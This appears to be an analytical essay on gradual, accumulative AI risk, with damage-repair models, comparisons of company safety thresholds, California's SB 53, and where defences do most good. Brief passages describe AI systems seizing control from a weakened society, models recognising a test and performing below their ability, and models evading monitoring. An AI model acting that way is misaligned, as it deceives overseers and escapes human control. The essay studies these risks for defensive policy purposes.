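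People might see all this happening and still not stop it. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, they come to depend on it at a time when it no longer needs their taxes. All of this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

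The argument is most convincing if AI can do nearly every job. As long as a few jobs still need people, those people may keep a lot of leverage. A hundred dockers can close a port by striking, and if automation leaves only five that the port needs, those five can close it too. But buying the loyalty of five people is much cheaper than buying the loyalty of a hundred, and the five may not use their leverage to help the other ninety-five.

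### Harms that weaken the response

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has unlimited ambitions.

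The harms make each other worse mainly by reducing society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Dealing with repeated attacks uses up money and staff, much as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so some of the most powerful people have the least reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

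Bales describes three ways this could end in catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power, or AI systems could make most important decisions with no human in charge. AI systems could also seize control from a society too divided to stop them. In that last case, graded harms make an all-or-nothing outcome more likely, because a takeover that would fail against a healthy society might succeed against a weakened one.

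He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, as NASA investigates ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will. He deliberately focuses on cases where AI's harms outweigh its benefits. In a note, he accepts that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. He explains how harms could compound but does not estimate how likely this is.

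### A model of damage and repair

A small calculation shows how harm that builds up gradually can end in a sudden collapse. Suppose that AI does I units of new damage to a society's institutions each year, that people repair 20% of the outstanding damage each year, and that the institutions collapse at 50 units. If Dₜ is the damage in year t, then

Dₜ₊₁ = 0.8Dₜ + I

Repairs remove 20% of the accumulated damage each year, so damage stops rising when it reaches five times the yearly inflow of new damage. With an inflow of 9, damage settles at 45 and the institutions survive. If the inflow then rises to 10.5, damage rises toward 52.5.

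| Years after the rise | Outstanding damage | Increase during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.00 | |
| 1 | 46.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 47.70 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 48.66 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 49.43 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 50.04 | 0.61 |

Damage grows more slowly every year until the institutions collapse, about five years after yearly harm rose by only a sixth. Someone watching the total would correctly see it levelling off but would not expect the collapse.

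This result depends on two assumptions. Because people repair a constant share of the damage, damage levels off at a ceiling that depends on the inflow, and a low enough inflow can continue forever without causing a collapse. If people could instead repair only a fixed 9 units a year, any inflow above 9 would make damage grow without limit, and an inflow of 10.5 would take it past 50 in the fourth year.

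The fixed limit makes the outcome sudden. Without it, total damage would eventually rise by a sixth, as the inflow did, and the harm would be graded throughout.

The model can also represent the weakening that Kasirzadeh describes. With an inflow of 5, damage settles at 25, and the institutions can survive any single shock smaller than 25 units. With an inflow of 9, a shock of 5 units destroys them. Bales's argument is about the repair rate. If the inflow stays at 9 but people start repairing only 17% of the damage each year, damage rises toward about 53 and passes 50 in the sixth year, even though AI does no more new harm than before.

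### Does society have such a limit?

Nobody has shown that real institutions have a limit like the one in the model, or where it would be. Kasirzadeh treats setting a critical threshold as outside the scope of her paper, and Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points among the questions for future research.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models the idea mathematically but also assumes the threshold. In his model, the loss is zero while a quantity α stays below a critical value and becomes large once α passes it. He derives how the chance of extreme losses depends on the chance that α crosses that value. He leaves open what α would measure in practice, suggesting computing power or the strength of attacks on a system. His results are useful if a threshold exists, but they don't show that one does.

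The best support comes from comparison with other systems. Vredenburgh describes how banks held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. While most banks still had enough, one that ran short could borrow from the others, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough across the system, the banks could no longer absorb a shock. The example shows that a connected system can have a threshold that isn't apparent from its early failures. But governments rescued the banks after the 2008 crisis, and regulators began testing how well they would withstand future shocks, so the example doesn't show that crossing a threshold is irreversible.

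A limit can also arise without anyone assuming it directly. Suppose that damage weakens people's ability to make repairs, as Bales argues, so that the share they repair each year falls steadily from 40% when there is almost no damage to zero at 100 units. The amount they repair each year is then

0.4D(1 − D/100)

which is never more than 10 units, the amount they repair when damage is at 50. With an inflow of 9, damage settles at about 34. With an inflow of 10.5, repairs can never catch up, and damage grows until people can repair nothing at all. The model contains no fixed point of collapse, yet a small rise in yearly harm still turns a stable society into a failing one. It replaces an assumption about a hidden limit with one about repair, which researchers could test by measuring how quickly institutions recover from disruption.

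### Gradual and irreversible

A gradual change can be irreversible. Hunters may take a century to wipe out a species, but nobody can bring it back. Engineers can restore power after a blackout, even though the blackout is sudden.

In the model with a fixed limit, people could cut the inflow from 10.5 back to 9 after three years, and damage would return to 45. If damage weakens repair, delay makes recovery harder. Once damage has reached 80, people can repair only 6.4 units a year, so damage would keep growing at an inflow of 9, and they would have to cut the inflow below 6.4 to reduce it. At 100 units they can repair nothing, so even an inflow of zero would not reduce the damage.

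Loss of influence can work the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that humanity is permanently disempowered only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone is not enough, because people routinely hand over tasks while keeping the power to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. A city that lets an AI system run its traffic lights can take back control next year, but this will be much harder in twenty years if its traffic engineers have retired and nobody has trained replacements. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will make those skills obsolete, which could be well before it does.

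People could also lose the means of reversing the change, because strikes and soldiers' refusals to obey orders work only if machines can't replace the strikers and soldiers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of legal entity for AI agents, answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax AI systems' earnings to support people who lose their jobs. This is a serious reply, because rich and well-organised groups often have to obey laws they dislike.

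Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less as politicians come to rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing laws mean. The dispute is partly about whether votes have power in themselves or only because the state needs the people who cast them. If voters in a heavily automated country imposed costly limits on AI against the wishes of the country's largest companies, and officials enforced them, that would be good evidence that votes still had power, but no country is yet automated enough to test this.

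### One protection may not be enough

Vredenburgh uses accumulative risk to challenge Cappelen and colleagues' argument about AI survival stories, in which humanity survives if any one of four protections works. One protection is that extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build. Vredenburgh replies that less powerful systems could still spread through banks, armies and governments and make them fragile together, so this technical barrier would not remove all the danger.

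Cappelen and colleagues' moderate optimist, who gives each protection a 50% chance of working, puts the risk of destruction at 6.25%. Suppose weaker AI still has a 5% chance of causing an unrecoverable collapse if powerful AI proves too hard to build. The optimist gives that condition a 50% chance, so this adds 2.5 percentage points and brings the total to 8.75%. The 5% is invented, but any chance above zero would raise the estimate.

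Accumulative risk also makes a ban less likely. If a system stays robust until it is close to a tipping point, the accidents that might have persuaded people to support a ban may remain small until it is too late for one to help.

Cautious people face a further difficulty, because whether a risk seems acceptable depends on how many decisions they consider at once. Suppose that each of a thousand uses of AI independently adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who considers them one at a time may reasonably approve every one, since each brings clear benefits for a tiny risk, but together they carry a risk of almost 10%. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle, which roughly tells people to avoid choices with a significant chance of very serious harm, doesn't specify whether to apply it to a single use or to all thousand.

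### What would count as evidence

Harm from AI-related incidents accumulates when some of the damage remains. A rising number of incidents would not by itself show this, because people might fully repair the damage from each. The clearest evidence would be that similar shocks did more harm than before, or that institutions took longer to recover from them.

Slower recovery would be a useful warning of collapse only in some cases. In the model where damage weakens repair, a small amount of extra damage shrinks by about 13% a year when the inflow is 9, but by only 4% a year when it is 9.9, so recovery slows as the society nears the point of no return. In the model with a fixed limit, people repair 20% of the damage every year until the collapse, so recovery times would give no warning. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict by calling for computer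 simulations and research on early-warning signals. That research would first have to establish whether damage weakens repair.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking loss of human influence through labour's and AI's shares of the economy, how many major business decisions AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still create. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of whether citizens can understand their own laws. The labour share has the longest record of these measures. They report that it had stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, so by early 2025 it showed no sign that people had become less necessary to the economy.

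Wages could be a misleading indicator of whether workers will keep their economic power. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, based on simulations by Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. Workers in that model earn more than ever not long before they lose most of their economic power.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use chatbots. Taking a chatbot's advice counts as disempowerment only if it leaves people with a distorted view of reality, leads them to judgements that aren't truly their own, or gets them to act against their own values. These patterns would be evidence of accumulating harm if they became more common over several years and the people affected found it harder to decide things for themselves afterwards. Researchers would still need to connect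 these changes in individuals to a loss of human influence over companies and governments.

### Would societies correct their course?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that worsens each problem but not feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also differ in their laws and traditions, so he doubts that one smooth process would disempower people everywhere.

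He is right that both accounts contain little about conflict, but he overstates how one-sided they are. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries within a general decline, and Kulveit and colleagues propose many ways for people to keep their influence. His historical examples are also only partly reassuring, because the machine-breakers failed to keep the machines out. Later factory workers won more by striking when employers needed their labour, but AI could end that need.

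Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance to become harder. A state with capable AI might predict protests and stop them before they grew, and countries that limited AI might fall behind those that didn't. Jedlička himself warns against assuming that societies will correct their problems because they have often done so before. He accepts that people could permanently lose control even while living peacefully alongside AI.

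Adaptation could keep damage in the repair model below 50. Suppose people became alarmed whenever damage passed 47 and repaired 25% of it that year instead of 20%. With an inflow of 10.5, damage would then hover around 47. But people would have to notice the damage in time and still be able to repair more.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible world around 2049 in which people don't notice that they are losing influence. Governments rush from one visible emergency to the next while people slowly lose their role in the economy. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve what AI systems recommend, and nobody can follow how the systems reached their conclusions. The scenario is speculative, but it shows a weakness in the argument from history. Workers who broke machines knew what they had lost and whom to blame,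 but people whose income and public services keep improving may not notice their loss of influence until they want something that the systems running the country don't provide.

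## How safety thresholds and defences treat each shape of harm

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety thresholds, levels of danger at which they promise stronger safeguards. When harm occurs only if every step of an attack succeeds, a threshold is useful only if a model reaches it before anyone completes the attack. Harm that occurs by degrees has no such deadline, but some losses will always fall below the threshold, and together they may exceed the losses above it.

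### What the company thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level must have safeguards before release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI promised a revision in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, but the 2025 version appears to have still been in force in December. The table paraphrases the wording that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

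| Company and level | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Automates complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without a person | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
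| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophe; a higher level covers expert-backed teams and damage far beyond Covid-19 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

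OpenAI's thresholds depend on capability, meaning what a model can do or help someone do. Google DeepMind's depend on expected harm, which also reflects how many people would use the help and how much damage they would cause. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyber without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's biological thresholds mix the two, since they describe a kind of help that counts only if the weapon it helps someone build could cause a catastrophe.

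Some of these thresholds are written for a completed chain of steps. Anthropic's covers both making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, so, read strictly, it would exclude a model that helped with everything except delivery. OpenAI's High level for biology covers only creating the threat, which is safer if some attackers can manage delivery by themselves. A model can reach OpenAI's High level for cyber by meeting either of two conditions, so one that never finishes an attack can still qualify by finding and exploiting flaws.

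An expected-harm threshold could in principle handle every shape of harm, because expected harm includes the total from a million small thefts as well as the damage from one disaster. But someone has to estimate the harm, and Google DeepMind's wording gives no figure for "severe".

The baseline matters too. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one instead, five successive models could each make success 20% more likely without any of them looking alarming, even though together they would make it about two and a half times as likely.

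Companies have often acted before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that the model had reached it. This caution suits all-or-nothing harms, because proof may not come until the attack happens.

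Vague wording makes it harder to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In discussing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that many models already gave the "significant help" described in its higher biological threshold, if the phrase was read very literally. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording.

A company has even more discretion when its policy sets no threshold. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyber, which triggered deployment safeguards and a restricted access programme. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated corporate network, but Anthropic's policy required no particular response because the company had dropped cyber as a category two months earlier.

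### Manipulation

OpenAI once had thresholds for persuasion as well. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original Critical level, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. No chatbot in the persuasion experiments came close to that, but a campaign can decide an election by changing one vote in fifty.

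OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported, because it decided that persuasion did not fit its new criteria. It now tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*. Because a risk must meet all five criteria, all-or-nothing harms are more likely to qualify. A harm that builds by degrees may be mild and reversible for years, and so fail two of the criteria until it is very large.

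thezvi found OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but doesn't think this relieves the company of responsibility. Google DeepMind went the other way in September 2025 and added a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, again with expected harm as the test. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy left persuasion out because the company thought it was not yet well enough understood.

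European rules have since brought manipulation back into OpenAI's plans. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet this code and Californian law, sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

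That is a reasonable position for a graded harm, because early losses are small, monitors can see them, and each fake account they remove reduces the damage. It is less reassuring just before an election, when a late discovery can't undo the result. It also offers little protection if the bias comes from the developer, which would be monitoring itself.

Two of the six routes fit the EU's list poorly. A coup could involve hacking or manipulation, but a president who orders loyal military robots through official channels needs neither. Slow loss of human influence fits even less well, because people might still be able to shut down any one model while depending on all of them together.

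### California's single-incident test

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a model had helped with the Tokyo subway attack, which killed 14 people and severely injured 50, the attack would have met the casualty threshold. The anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, would not have met it.

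The single-incident test leaves out harm spread over many small events. In the estimates by Anterola and colleagues, the added phishing costs $19.2 billion a year, but each theft is a hundred-thousandth of the size the law requires. Only two of their ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion per success on average, and together these add about $10 million a year to the total expected harm of $67.9 billion. The figures are guesses, and some incidents are much larger than the averages suggest, but the test would still exclude nearly all of the estimated harm.

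It makes sense to draw the line there because police, banks and fraud laws already deal with small crimes, and a rule that counted every scam would apply to email as well as AI. Investigators can also trace one disaster more easily than a general rise in crime. But it isn't always clear what counts as one incident. When hackers reached the refrigerators of hundreds of French supermarkets, that could count as one incident or several hundred. For an attack through a widely shared weakness, the legal result may depend on how the incidents are counted.

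The law's enforcement is also limited. Anterola and colleagues note that the law penalises a company for breaking its own safety framework, not for failing to meet a threshold that applies to all companies.

### The first completed attack as a trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared cyber threshold that would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model's completion rate on AISI's 32-step corporate range is distinguishable from zero. Evaluators would fix the number of runs in advance and allow 100 million tokens for each. Higher thresholds would cover finding software flaws independently and breaking into hardened targets.

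They give three reasons for preferring this yes-or-no rule to a minimum rate such as 5%. No model before 2026 had completed the range, so they think the first completion marks a real change in capability. A company can dispute the choice of 5% more easily than the difference between no completions and some. The first models to complete the range were also the ones in which OpenAI and AISI had separately recognised a meaningful level of danger.

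To prevent "a single noisy draw" from deciding the result, they add a statistical condition. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* is a standard range for the true success rate behind an observed count, and its lower end must be above zero. With one success in n runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate p at which

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

For ten runs, this gives 0.25%. The lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, whatever the number of runs, and is exactly zero otherwise. The condition therefore adds nothing, and the rule requires only one completion.

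One completion proves that a model can finish the range, but a capable model may not finish it during the test. If the model's true completion rate is p, its chance of triggering the rule in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True completion rate | Chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs | In 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |

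The rule therefore does contain a minimum rate, which depends on the number of runs. A model has an even chance of triggering the rule at a true rate of 6.7% with ten runs, or 1.4% with fifty. The proposal doesn't specify the number of runs, so companies would argue about that instead of a percentage.

A model that fails all ten runs could still have a completion rate as high as about 26%, the upper limit at one-sided 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Anterola and colleagues list the rate as below 5% for models that failed all ten or fifteen runs, but even after fifteen failures the limit is 18% at the same confidence level. This weakens their first reason, since some models from before 2026 might have finished occasionally if run more often.

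A stricter rule would require the company to show that its model's completion rate is low. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, evaluators would need 59 runs without a completion. At about $85 a run with Claude Opus 4.6, the test would cost about $5,000, which is trivial for a company that trains such models. The result would hold only for the token budget tested, and a determined attacker could pay for a larger one.

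The rule would have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike, which is an advantage over the actual policies. But every leading model now passes the rule's lowest threshold, and AISI's results on its hardened network suggest that the newest models are close to passing the highest one. The rule also takes effect too late for graded harm, since by the paper's own estimates most of the added losses don't require a completed chain.

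### Why biology has no such trigger

Anterola and colleagues could not propose a comparable rule for biology because they found no suitable test. They wanted one that leading models have not yet mastered, that more than one organisation has validated, and that covers every step in the chain. Question-and-answer tests cover only the early stages, and no existing test measures delivery. Anthropic's expert trials cover more of the chain, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

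Expert estimates can't easily fill the gap. Experts may be able to use breach reports and cyber range results to correct a bad guess about cyberattacks, but they have nothing comparable for biological attacks.

They therefore describe the threshold they would want once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much AI improves the chance of success at each stage, with a range of uncertainty, and thousands of simulated cases would combine these estimates. The threshold would be met if AI at least doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of those cases, and if the improvement came mainly from acquisition, formulation and delivery. The last condition prevents excellent AI answers about planning from triggering the threshold when later barriers remain.

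Using the 90th percentile means acting when there is about a one-in-ten chance that the true effect is at least a doubling. The laboratory trial with novices shows how cautious that is. Its statistical model estimated that AI made completing the three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the 90th percentile is just under 2. A trial that found no clear benefit would almost have met the numerical part of the rule, mainly because it was too small to exclude a doubling. It would have failed the other part because it tested neither formulation nor delivery.

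Even a working version would allow some attacks that SB 53 counts as catastrophic, because Anterola and colleagues designed it for mass-casualty attacks, whereas the law's threshold is 50 people.

### Where a defence does the most good

When harm requires every step in a chain to succeed, halving the chance of success at any one step halves the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Cutting an easy step's chance from 90% to 45% helps as much as cutting a hard step's from 2% to 1%. Defenders can therefore choose whichever step is easiest to obstruct, even though attackers gain most from help at the bottleneck.

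This holds only if the attacker can't try again. A step that succeeds 45% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. Blocking repeated attempts can therefore matter more than making each attempt harder. Detection is especially effective against long chains. An intruder with a 5% chance of being caught at each step has an 81% chance of getting through four steps undetected, but only a 19% chance of getting through 32.

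Companies apply the same multiplication to their own safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, including isolated computers and monitoring, that reduce dependence on any single one. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same trick defeats every layer, one in ten does. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. Its monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. That could interrupt a 15-hour attack, but perhaps not a ten-minute one.

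Where attackers have a choice of routes, closing one may achieve little, because it stops only the attempts that would have succeeded by that route and failed by all the others. With two independent routes that each work 90% of the time, closing one lowers the chance of success from 99% to 90%. For example, checking orders for synthetic DNA is more valuable if an attacker has no other way to obtain a biological agent. Blocking something all the routes share is worth much more than blocking a single route.

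Defenders may not have listed every route. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapt a method that engineers use to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents from the failure rates of a plant's parts (*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025). They warn that an AI system can find ways to cause a failure that nobody put on the assessors' diagram. They therefore use broad bands of probability and have assessors record their assumptions. A diagram can show where known attacks are weakest, but a low estimate of total risk may only mean that the assessors missed a route.

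In a graded pathway, a defence that only partly works still reduces the harm. By Anterola and colleagues' estimates, a filter that stopped a tenth of the added phishing would prevent $1.9 billion of losses a year. Limits on access also work well against graded crime. The paper's guess is that restricting a Mythos-level model to vetted users would cut the exposure to low-skilled criminals a thousandfold, but the exposure to the most capable states only elevenfold, because states can pose as legitimate customers. On those guesses, vetting does least against the attackers most likely to complete a long chain of steps.

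Small changes matter most near a threshold in the harm. In a simple epidemic model, lowering the number of people each patient infects from 3.0 to 2.8 reduces the share of the population infected from 94% to 92.5%. The same size of reduction, from 1.1 to 0.9, prevents a large outbreak. But defenders often don't know where the threshold is, particularly for the health of institutions, so they need a margin wide enough to allow for errors in their estimate.

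### Partial scores as early warning

A partial score can show progress before any model completes the chain. Claude Opus 4.6 got, on average, halfway through the corporate range about two months before Mythos Preview first finished it, so a company that had started building safeguards at the halfway point would have had those two months to work on them.

Such a score can also overstate the danger, because a model may complete many easy steps and then stall for a long time at a hard one, as GLM-5.2 did after step 11. If companies restrict models whenever an average rises, customers lose useful capabilities, and people may take the next warning less seriously. A low score may understate the danger if the model had too few tokens or poor instructions, or if it recognised the test and performed below its ability.

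Testing the hard steps separately avoids some of these problems. Suppose a chain has two halves, each with a 10% chance of success, so the whole chain succeeds 1% of the time. Ten full runs have only a 10% chance of including a success. If evaluators instead prepare a starting point halfway and run each half ten times, which takes about the same effort, they have a 42% chance of seeing at least one success on each half. The result could still mislead, because a prepared starting point is tidier than the one a model would reach by itself. Short tests also don't show whether the model would lose track of a long task.

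Partial scores are least reliable for AI takeover, because a system might conceal its abilities. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. A safeguard introduced only at that tier would come after monitoring, the main means of detection, had failed.

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports on a November 2026 proposal that would set limits earlier. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to pass certain levels of general capability without adequate safeguards, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor the model. One suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity tends to improve smoothly, so it could provide a warning before any attack was possible,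 but it can't show which dangerous skills a model has gained.

Anterola and colleagues suggest watching the speed of progress as well. Their threshold for automated AI research is progress at least five times faster than trend for three months. They estimate that Mythos Preview's gain over Claude Opus 4.5 was about 2.7 times the trend. A model would cross the threshold only after the acceleration had happened. Measuring speed could still be useful for takeover risk, because faster progress leaves fewer models that could serve as a useful warning.
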